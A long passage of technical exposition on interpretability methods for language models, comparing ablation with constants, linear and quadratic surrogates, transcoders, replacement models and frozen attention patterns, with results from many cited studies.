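Zero is the right constant for testing how the model would perform without a component, because a zero output adds nothing to the stream. Replacing a component's output with its mean is equivalent to adding the same vector for every input. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used both facts in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to reduce GPT-2 small to smaller models for single tasks. Working backwards from the last layer, they ablated one component at a time and permanently removed it if the predictions barely changed. The resulting models had up to 83% fewer parameters.

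Setting a component to zero is also a fair way to test the effect of removing its information if the model was trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero during training. Later components in such a model have learned to treat a zero as missing information. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to locate.

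An experimenter using a mean has to choose which inputs to average over. Suppose a head detects that a person's name should come next. Its output is roughly the same on every Mary-and-John prompt, so its average over those prompts contains the same signal, and mean ablation shows almost no gap. Averaging over ordinary text would remove the signal and might reveal a large gap. Both results can be correct, because the first measures whether the head helps the model distinguish one prompt from another within the task, and the second measures whether it helps the model do the task at all. An optimal constant fitted to the task has the same limitation as the task mean.

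Counterfactual ablation narrows the question further, because the edited prompt can differ from the original in just one respect. According to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the choice of ablation defines the task that a circuit has to perform, so no single circuit is correct for a given set of prompts. The study re-examined three published circuits. Under more precise tests, the circuit for the Mary-and-John task accounted for much less of the model's behaviour than earlier work had reported.

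The edited prompt also has to match the original word for word almost everywhere, and for many tasks no such prompt exists. If an experimenter changes "Paris is a city in the country of" to "Paris is not a city in the country of", every word after "not" shifts one position, so the component's output at "city" in the edited prompt replaces its output at "in" in the original. Resampling has the same weakness. Li and Janson found that it did relatively little harm on a task about years, where every prompt had the same template, and much more on the Mary-and-John task, where sentence structures varied. Resampling is therefore best for prompts with a shared template.

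Optimal ablation avoids these restrictions and is the best choice for measuring how much a component's information matters, but it requires a separate fitting process for each component or circuit.

Whichever constant the experimenter chooses, a control can show whether the replacement harms a specific ability or the model in general. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* describes a test on a small set of neurons in which the input to the nonlinear function σ was set to zero whenever it was negative, and positive inputs were left alone. Perplexity rose substantially, and performance on grammar tests fell sharply. As a control, the researchers did the same to many more neurons outside the set, until perplexity had risen by the same amount. Grammar stayed largely intact, but scores on other benchmarks fell further than in the first test. Because perplexity rose equally in both tests,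 general damage to the model alone is unlikely to explain the grammar failures.

### Keeping a few parts and replacing the rest

The same substitutes can test whether a small set of components or connections is sufficient for a task. Spoofing is a bigger risk in these tests because thousands of substitutes act at once.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, counting each component's effect on each later one. Li and Janson searched for circuits of about 1,000 connections that could perform the Mary-and-John task. When they ablated the remaining connections with optimal constants, the best circuit had a gap 32% smaller than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than under mean ablation and 88% smaller than under resampling.

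The choice also affected their judgement of a circuit that other researchers had assembled by hand. Under the other ablations, automatic searches found smaller circuits with gaps 84 to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's, which suggested that the researchers had missed most of the mechanism. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the hand-built circuit was nearly right and that spoofing had worsened its earlier scores. They also say the fitted constants might instead switch on a mechanism that the intact model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many idle mechanisms would waste capacity.

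Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

A broader version of the test keeps only a small fraction of the neurons on every token of ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLP blocks (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, the experts picked for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. Loss rose by only 2.9%.

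The test shows that the weak activations, taken together, contribute little to the average prediction. This doesn't mean the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the experimenters choose a new set for every token, and a neuron they set to zero on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The values they replace are also the ones already closest to zero. And the ablation is only partial, because the choice of neurons depends on the input, so the pattern of zeros carries information about the text.

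A replacement rate from one model may not hold for others, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This time the allowed rise in loss was fixed at 2.9%, and the question was how many neurons each model had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP blocks. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose:

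| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone who hopes to explain a prediction by reading them, and by that count larger models are harder to explain.

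Goodfire's figure also depends on which neurons we count. Besides the experts that the router picks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If we include its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same rise in loss, so the model still needs only a small minority of its neurons on each token.

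A small set of neurons can be sufficient without being necessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off while models recalled facts, and found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Both findings can be true if several of the strong neurons carry overlapping evidence for the same answer, so that the model needs some of them but no particular one.

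### The same output, computed differently

Replacing a component with a constant can't show how the component arrives at its outputs, because the gap depends only on those outputs and on what later components do with them. For example, one component could add two-digit numbers by looking up the sum in a stored table, and another by adding the digits and carrying the one. If the two produce the same output for every input, every ablation in this section gives the same gap for both.

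Li and Janson describe an extension in which the experimenter fits several constants instead of one and, for each input, uses whichever gives the smallest loss. If a few constants bring the gap close to zero, the component is in effect sorting its inputs into a few classes. In the worked example, the constants 0 and 4 would reduce the gap from 4 to 0. Because the experimenter finds the right constant for each input by trying them all, the result shows how many classes there are, but not which property of the input the component detects or how it detects it.

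Testing a claim about what a component responds to requires a substitute that varies with the input. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of individual neurons and had another model use them to predict each neuron's activation, token by token. They then replaced the real activations with the predictions, focusing on text where the neurons fired strongly. This repaired 73% of the ablation damage that such a method could repair. Even a good prediction of when a neuron fires doesn't explain how earlier layers produce its activation. Replacing a component with a fitted linear map instead tests whether the task needs the component's nonlinearity.

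## Replacing a part with a linear map or another fitted function

To build a linear surrogate for an MLP block, an experimenter runs the model on a sample of text and records two vectors at every token: x, which enters the block after normalization, and y, which leaves it. Ridge regression then finds the W and b that minimize

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution has an exact formula:

W = C_yx (C_xx + λI)⁻¹ and b = ȳ − Wx̄

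Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, C_xx is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ over the sample, and C_yx is the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. The inputs to a block can vary tens of millions of times more in some directions than in others. The λ term keeps W from growing large in directions where the sample hardly varies.

The experimenter then replaces the block with Wx + b and measures the gap on text not used in the fitting, because W is large enough to fit chance patterns in the sample. In GPT-2 Medium, W has more than a million entries, and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted it to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

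Using the formula is safer than training W in small steps. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, tried both on the second MLP block of GPT-2 small. After 3,000 steps, the trained map explained about 25% of the variance in the block's output, while the map from the formula explained 95%. Training would have needed about 50,000 steps to catch up. An experimenter who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the block was strongly nonlinear.

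### Comparing the map with a constant

To see how much of a block's work is linear, we can compare the map's gap with a constant's. Suppose the best constant raises the loss by 2.0 and the best linear map raises it by 0.3. The map recovers

(2.0 − 0.3) / 2.0 = 85%

of the cost, and the model loses the other 15% because the map has no nonlinearity. Neither figure is enough alone. If the constant had cost 0.31, the same 0.3 for the map would mean that almost everything useful in the block was nonlinear. If the costs were 0.02 and 0.01, the block would hardly matter to the task at all.

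The best linear map is guaranteed to do no worse than the best constant only if the experimenter fits both to the model's loss. Ridge regression instead minimizes the squared error in the block's output. By that criterion the best constant is the mean, which, as we saw, did more damage than zero in the last MLP block of Mistral 7B. A regression map can go wrong in the same way, by producing in-between values that later components don't normally receive. It could even have a larger gap than Li and Janson's optimal constant.

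One remedy is to start from the regression solution and adjust W and b to lower the loss. But with a million adjustable numbers, the map might learn to correct mistakes in the model's predictions that the original block never corrected. Measuring the loss against the original model's predictions means that such corrections no longer lower it.

Whipp's results show that how well a map fits a block's output can be a poor guide to how much the map raises the model's loss. The study covers all 36 MLP blocks in three small models. Whipp scored each map by R², the share of the variance in the block's output that it explains on held-out text. In llama-160m, the map for the first block had an R² of 0.96, but inserting it raised perplexity by 76, from a base of about 41. In GPT-2 small, the map for the first block had a lower R² of 0.79, but raised perplexity by only 2.6, from about 64.

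One reason is that R² weights each output by its variance. If a block writes two numbers, with variances of 99 and 1, a map that predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all has an R² of 0.99. Substituting that map would still remove all the information that later components get from the second number. The third block of GPT-2 small is close to this case. Almost all its output variance lies in a single direction, and R² is 0.996 overall but only 0.16 for the median output. In the first block of Pythia-160M, by contrast, R² is 0.92 overall and 0.89 for the median output, so the map fits many of the outputs well.

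Only the loss gap shows whether the model can do without the nonlinearity, but R² is still useful for describing a block. R² was stable when Whipp changed the text from Wikipedia to *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

### One MLP block at a time

Balogh replaced single MLP blocks with linear maps in six models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text:

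| Model | Blocks tested | Cheapest block | Costliest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first block degraded performance the most, while replacing any one of blocks 7 to 15 (counting from zero) degraded it by less than 4%. The table omits the first block of GPT-2 Medium, where Balogh describes the damage as catastrophic. Including it would widen the range for that model.

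Balogh takes the small increases in perplexity as evidence that most MLP computation is nearly linear. That may be true, but the figures don't include the increase from replacing each block with a constant. If linearizing a block raises perplexity by 1.6%, the block may do a lot of linear work or very little work of any kind. Balogh also mentions the second possibility, noting that if a block adds only a small vector to a large residual stream, the whole layer looks linear whatever the block computes. Average perplexity also hides damage to rare skills, so a block could be vital for a particular task even if linearizing it barely changes the average.

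The two families differ so much that there is no general rule about which blocks need their nonlinearity. Balogh attributes the difference to their layout. In GPT-2 the MLP block takes the stream as input after attention has added its results, while in Pythia both take the same stream in parallel, which may leave the MLP block more to compute. Whipp argues instead that linearity is learned. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function σ, but R² for the second block is 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. This rules out σ as the explanation, but not layout, the encoding of word positions or training data, which all differ between the two models. Training one design several times on different data would better test whether linearity is learned.

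### Which tokens need the nonlinearity

An average cost of 2% could mean that every token suffers slightly or that a few suffer badly. Balogh measured the difference in loss at each token,

δ = loss with the linear map − loss with the original block

and found that a few suffer badly. In block 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ was 0.003, while the top 5% of tokens had a δ above 0.45.

To recognize those tokens in advance, Balogh trained a gate, a classifier that uses the block's input to send each token either to the linear map or to the original block. The simplest gate has one weight per input dimension plus a constant, and larger gates were not consistently better. In the GPT-2 models, gates sent 25 to 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

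That result is less impressive than it seems, because if replacing a block on every token worsens performance by 2%, replacing it on a random 40% of tokens should worsen it by roughly 0.8%, without any gate. The gates were also poor at identifying which tokens needed the block. Given one token that did and one that didn't, they ranked the two correctly only 54 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

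An early explanation of the gates' decisions failed when Balogh tested it on more text. The decisions had correlated with whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "of", which suggested an intelligible rule. But thirteen properties of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in δ at the three depths examined. Balogh also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity of block 12. Of these, 149 appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles to check. Only 47 of the 149 still needed the nonlinearity, and for 40 the linear map did better than the original block. The correlation between a token's average δ in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and between Wikipedia and fiction it was −0.06.

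Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context. The paper gives strong evidence against a fixed list of tokens, but only weak evidence that context predicts the need. In the last block, a gate given only the contextual part of the input ranked pairs correctly 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a gate given only the token. In block 12, the figures were 57.5% and 56.8%. The gates may predict poorly partly because δ depends on which word comes next in the text, which isn't part of any gate's input. Comparing the altered model's predictions with the original model's would remove this noise.

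### Whether some blocks do harm

Balogh makes a stronger claim, that some MLP blocks in the middle of GPT-2 Medium are "actively harmful". The main evidence comes from replacing four of them, in layers 10 to 13, with frozen linear maps and then fine-tuning the rest of the model on Wikipedia text:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Four linear maps, no further training | +17.9% |
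| Four linear maps, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | −10.2% |
| Four linear maps, longer fine-tuning | −13.5% |
| Original blocks, fine-tuning alone | −14.8% |
| Trained mixture of the original blocks and the linear maps | −17.3% |

The 10.2% improvement doesn't show that the model is better off without the four blocks, because fine-tuning alone improved it by 14.8%. Even with longer training, the linearized model ended with a perplexity about 1.5% higher than this control's. If the blocks were harmful, the linearized model should have ended with the lower perplexity.

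Balogh relies on the last row, where the model did beat the control. However, that version keeps the four blocks and uses trained gates to blend each block's output with that of its linear map, giving the original block an average weight of about 36%. The result suggests that a block and a linear map together can do better than the block alone, which is unsurprising because the map adds a million parameters to each layer.

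Balogh also reports that gates improved perplexity at 4 of 23 layers without any fine-tuning of the model. The largest improvement was 0.10%, and a difference that small could arise just because Balogh picked the best of four kinds of gate for each layer.

Whipp had the same problem and used a similar control. Replacing the second MLP block in GPT-2 small with a linear map raised perplexity by 0.77. After 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text, the altered model's perplexity was 6.92 points lower than the original model's. But training the original block for the same 200 steps lowered perplexity by 20.70 points. GPT-2 had not seen Wikipedia in its original training, so training any part that could adapt to it lowered perplexity, and the larger original block adapted more. A fair comparison therefore requires giving the intact model the same training as the altered one.

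### Whole layers, and several at once

The influential early paper *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) fitted a linear map from the stream before each layer to the stream after it. In many models the linearity score, which is the share of variance in the later stream that the map explains, was about 0.99. This made transformers look almost entirely linear.

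Most of that score comes from the stream itself. Suppose the stream entering a layer has variance 99, and the layer adds something with variance 1 that no linear map could predict. Copying the stream unchanged then scores 0.99, although nothing the layer computed was linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this, and when they subtracted the incoming stream and scored only what each layer added, the linearity score fell considerably.

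Salfati scored the linear fit only on what each layer adds to its input. In Mistral 7B, R² rose with depth, from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. Replacing the whole last layer, including attention, with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71. Skipping only that layer's MLP block raised it by 3.05, so the map preserved some of the layer's useful computation.

Replacing five layers in sequence raised perplexity by 151. Salfati gives two reasons. The first map's error stays in the stream and adds to the errors of later maps. It also changes what the later maps read. Let ε₁ be the error from the first map and ε₂ the error the second map would make on its normal input. The second map receives x + ε₁ instead of x, so the combined error is

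ε₁ + ε₂ + Wε₁

where W is the second map's matrix. With more layers there are more such terms, and the inputs move further from those on which the experimenter fitted the maps.

Over the five replacements, the R² of the maps fell from 0.94 to 0.60, which Salfati attributes to the shifting inputs. Salfati doesn't state whether this run used Mistral 7B or GPT-2, the other model in the study. In the intact Mistral 7B, the layer six places before the last had an R² of only 0.64, so if the run went backwards through that model, some of the fall came from the layers themselves. In GPT-2, layers scored about 0.95 throughout, so the shifting inputs would have to account for nearly all of the fall.

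Balogh's figures show the same kind of build-up in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing any single MLP block from layer 2 to layer 15 causes an increase of at most 2.5%. If these increases multiplied, replacing four blocks would cause an increase of at most 10%, and replacing twelve at most 34%. The measured increases were 17.9% and 246%. The comparison is rough because Balogh measured single and joint replacements on different stretches of text, but the gap for twelve blocks is too wide for that to explain. A set of blocks can therefore be important even if each one seems dispensable when tested alone.

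The experimenter could correct for the shift by refitting each map to the altered stream before moving to the next layer. But later maps would learn to correct earlier maps' errors, so the gap would no longer measure what the original layers contributed.

Attention layers can tolerate more replacements. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced some of the 32 attention layers in Mistral 7B with linear maps and left the MLP blocks in place. They chose the layers whose outputs correlated most strongly with linear combinations of their inputs. The model averaged 70.2 on eight benchmarks when intact, 70.0 with eight attention layers linearized, and 68.3 with twelve linearized. Removing twelve attention layers gave 66.5, so the linear maps recovered about half of the loss, although the removal method may have picked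 different layers.

These maps take only the vector at the current position as input, so they can't move information from one word to another. The small loss with eight layers linearized suggests either that moving information in those layers mattered little for these benchmarks, or that the remaining 24 layers could compensate. When Erdogan and colleagues replaced whole layers instead, the average fell to 59.4 with eight replaced and 49.4 with twelve.

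### Quadratic maps and transcoders

When a linear map fits a part poorly, a richer substitute can show what kind of nonlinearity is missing. A quadratic map, the next step up from a linear map, adds products of pairs of inputs. A product can represent a simple conjunction, since it is large only when both inputs are large. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the best polynomial approximations to a network. Their quadratic maps explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs of the networks they studied.

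Whipp's results were much less encouraging. Adding up to 16 products to each linear map typically raised R² by less than 0.01, and never by more than 0.13. The two findings are compatible, because a block with 768 inputs has nearly 300,000 possible products, and the part of its output that the linear map misses may depend on many of them. R² was again a poor guide to loss. In the first block of llama-160m, the products raised R² by only 0.002 but cut the increase in perplexity from 76 to 43.

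Transcoders lack a simple formula, but their parts are easier to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed them in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder is an MLP trained to predict the original block's output from its input. It is much wider than the original, but training encourages only a few of its neurons, or features, to be active on any token. Because it predicts the block's output, a transcoder can take the block's place, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which also has sparse features but reconstructs its own input.

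A transcoder is simpler than the original block only in that fewer parts are active at once. A small gap means that a few features per token can reproduce the block's useful output, but it does not show whether the block is linear. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) makes the related proposal that ordinary MLP blocks behave like sets of smaller blocks, only a few of which are active at a time. The claim covers only the inputs that reach the block when the model processes text, and the same limit applies to every fitted substitute in this section.

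In practice the gap is considerable. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a transcoder on the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. It had 32,768 features, of which up to 32 could be active on each token, and a linear term, so it was in effect a linear surrogate with a sparse correction. Replacing the MLP block with it raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on only a quarter of the data. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) argues more generally that sparse approximations of this kind reconstruct a layer too poorly to be practical replacements.

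### Written descriptions in place of features

Paulo and Belrose then tested whether short descriptions of the features could replace the calculation of their activations. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. Llama 3 8B read each description with a new passage and predicted, on a scale from zero to ten, how active the feature would be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose put these predictions into the transcoder in place of the real activations.

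With all the features predicted from their descriptions, the loss matched that of a version of Pythia-160M trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Replacing the block's output with zero increased the loss by about as much. The descriptions therefore contributed almost nothing measurable, even compared with zero, which is usually a worse substitute than the best constant.

The main problem was false alarms. If a predictor wrongly marks 1% of inactive features as active, it produces about 330 false alarms on every token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The actual rate was around 20%, or more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature would be active about as often as it really is. This removed most of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions. The rescaling was imprecise. When they matched the predictions to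 the true distribution of activations in the test sample, the rewritten model did better than the zero baseline.

Tigges and colleagues had more success with descriptions of neurons, but they concentrated on text where the neurons fired strongly. Such text tests whether a description covers the cases where a neuron fires. Descriptions that replace a whole block must also exclude the cases where a feature doesn't fire, for thousands of features at once.

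### Mixtures of linear maps

Even an accurate transcoder may compute its output differently from the block. Researchers at Anthropic found transcoder features for individual sums, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together they work like a lookup table. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. If so, the transcoder gets the right answers by a different method from the model's.

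Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore tried a substitute built from many linear maps:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

In each term, the matrix UₜVₜ transforms the input only when the function φ is positive, and φ is zero unless the input points far enough in the direction eₜ. This mixture replaces the original block with a combination of a few maps from a large collection, whereas Balogh's gate chooses between one linear map and the original block. Barez and colleagues explain that a single rotation can then represent modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock), without a separate feature for each case.

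In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, mixtures had lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active parts. The smallest mixtures did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether the substitutes responded to small changes in the input as the original block did. This is a stricter test, since two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes. They compared the matrices of slopes (Jacobians) in a smaller, 18-layer model, and the mixtures again came closer to the original. One reason to expect this is that each active transcoder feature responds to change in only one direction, so 50 active features can respond in at most 50 directions, while a single map in the mixture could respond in up to 512.

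Lindsey and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They could interpret when a map was active about as easily as they could interpret transcoder features, but they often found it harder to explain what the map did. One "France" map, for example, carried a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds little to what the features already show.

### Replacing every MLP block

With a substitute for every MLP block, an experimenter can build a complete replacement model and study it instead of the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the vector of feature activations at layer k, the substitute for the MLP output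 at layer n is

ŷ(n) = Σₖ W(k→n) a(k), summed over k ≤ n

where W(k→n) is the matrix that carries features from layer k to layer n.

The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token. Its average reconstruction error was 11.5%. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features had about 235 active on each token and an error of 21.7%.

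When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. To make the test fairly difficult, they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Match rates depend heavily on the prompts, so figures from different studies aren't comparable. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, but this was a far narrower test, with 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process it studied.

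Errors build up with transcoders much as they do with linear maps. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers at every image position.

To avoid this build-up, Ameisen and colleagues do most of their analysis on a local replacement model, which they make separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference y − ŷ between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization fixed. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it for any features.

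The error terms also show where the explanation is incomplete, because they affect later features but nothing in the local model explains where they come from. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in deliberately garbled spelling, to write malware, and the model refused. Almost everything active on the garbled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to what the model had recognized in the request.

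A better test is to change something in both models and compare the effects. One layer after a change, the effects in the 18-layer model and its local replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over the following layers. Predictions about single features were more accurate. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. Ameisen and colleagues caution that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't guarantee that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original model.

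Cross-layer transcoders can obscure where a computation happens. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in layer 1 that wrote directly to later layers. This makes the explanation shorter, but if the original model passes the information along in steps, the replacement puts the computation in the wrong layers.

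The training penalty encourages this kind of shortcut. It grows with a feature's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the concatenated length is √2. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. At equal activation, and before the penalty levels off, the single early feature therefore has a smaller penalty, even if the original model computes the second output later. Separate transcoders for each layer can't learn this shortcut, so they are the safer choice for locating a computation, although they matched the original model's predictions less often.

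## Freezing attention

Freezing a head's attention pattern can show how much a task depends on where the model looks. The head's full calculation has three steps:

S(t, s) = (Q h(t)) · (K h(s)) / √d

A(t, s) = exp S(t, s) / Σᵤ exp S(t, u)

output at t = O · Σₛ A(t, s) · V · h(s)

The matrices Q and K turn the stream into query and key vectors of length d, and the score S measures how well a query matches a key. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Freezing the pattern means replacing these weights with fixed numbers, so only the values, V · h(s), still depend on the current input.

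The fixed attention weights can be a head's average pattern over many inputs, which tests whether a trained model needs attention patterns that vary with the input. They can also come from a normal run on the same input. The experimenter then changes something else in the model and measures which effects remain when the attention patterns can't change. Or the experimenter can set attention at random before training and never train it, which shows what a network can learn without trained attention. Researchers call all three methods frozen attention, so it is easy to cite a result from one method for a question that another tests.

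Suppose an attention head reads from two tokens, whose values are 10 and 2 on both prompt A and prompt B. Its attention pattern is (0.9, 0.1) on A and (0.1, 0.9) on B.

| Pattern | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Average, (0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 6 |
| Saved from each prompt and reused on it | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Random and fixed, say (0.3, 0.7) | 4.4 | 4.4 |

With the average pattern, the head no longer distinguishes the prompts, but it still passes on content. If the first value rose to 20, the output would rise to 11. The saved pattern makes no difference until the experimenter changes something else. If the first value on prompt A falls from 10 to 6, the output falls by 0.9 × 4, to 5.6. But in the original model, the same change might also have moved the pattern to (0.1, 0.9), which would have made the output 2.4. With the random pattern, 4.4 is only a starting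 point, because training can adjust the values and everything after the head.

### One average pattern for every input

The best-known test of average patterns is now mainly of historical interest. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, studied BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. These models read a whole text at once and learn by filling in missing words, whereas today's chatbots write one token after another. For each head, the researchers averaged the pattern over N texts, entry by entry:

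C(t, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ(t, s)

This average is computed position by position, so the texts have to line up. Hassid and colleagues moved the end-of-sentence marker to a fixed place in every input.

Replacing every attention pattern with its average lowered scores on six English tasks by a mean of 8%. Replacing half of them barely lowered scores, and a few models improved slightly. To choose that half, the researchers blended each head's own pattern with the average, learned the best proportions on the task, and froze the heads where the average had the most weight.

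Hassid and colleagues kept the models' own weights fixed but trained a new classifier on top of each version, altered or not. The classifier takes input from every layer, and on tasks about whole sentences it also combines the positions, so it can do some of attention's work itself. The 8% drop therefore measures how much useful information a new classifier can still find, not how much worse the original models would perform with frozen patterns. It isn't a loss gap under Li and Janson's rule that only the component may change.

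The researchers also removed attention altogether by setting every pattern to zero. This control makes the main result easier to interpret. For the smaller RoBERTa, the scores were as follows (the last column, calculated from the rounded scores, gives the share of attention's benefit that the average patterns preserved):

| Task | Original | Average patterns | No attention | Benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
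| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Spotting paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

On several tasks, the classifier did fairly well with no attention at all, so freezing the patterns could not have lowered the score much. The paraphrase test is the weakest evidence, since some altered models scored close to what they would get by always giving the most common answer. Results varied widely among the tasks where attention mattered most. RoBERTa needed information from other words to find names, but freezing its attention patterns hardly affected how well it did so. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, freezing the patterns removed most of the benefit of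 attention. The grammar score fell by about a third, although Hassid and colleagues give 20% as the largest drop.

The average patterns may explain why freezing attention often reduced performance only slightly. In about 90% of them, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special markers. Averages from a different dataset worked just as well. Hassid and colleagues point out that a better constant pattern may exist. In the worked example, the head never produces the average pattern.

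Performance fell much more when the models had to predict missing words. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, multiplying perplexity by roughly 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models adapted less easily because they had specialized in this task during training. In support, they tested ELECTRA, which had instead learned to spot replaced words, and its log perplexity rose by only 0.44. However, ELECTRA was much worse at predicting words to begin with (a log perplexity of about 3.5, against 2 for the others), so its performance had less room to fall. Word prediction may also simply depend more than the other tasks on attending to the right words.

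Among the six models, the better ones lost more from freezing, so the 8% figure may not apply to today's much stronger models.

Evidence from generative models is mixed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in most heads of Gemma-3-4B, tokens attend either to the start-of-text marker or mainly to themselves. Individual heads seemed to keep the same pattern whatever the input, so an average pattern should approximate them well. Erdogan and colleagues were able to replace eight of Mistral 7B's attention layers with linear maps that move no information between positions, which also suggests that some attention is dispensable.

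But *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B on passages from novels and found that nearly half were most specialized in reading content words at least 65 tokens back. Such reading made up only 18.4% of attention, excluding attention to markers and similar positions that absorb weight but supply little content. A relevant word can be 70 tokens back in one passage and 700 in another, so averaging attention by position would blur this kind of reading. Both findings come from observing attention patterns, and only a substitution would show how much those patterns matter to the output.

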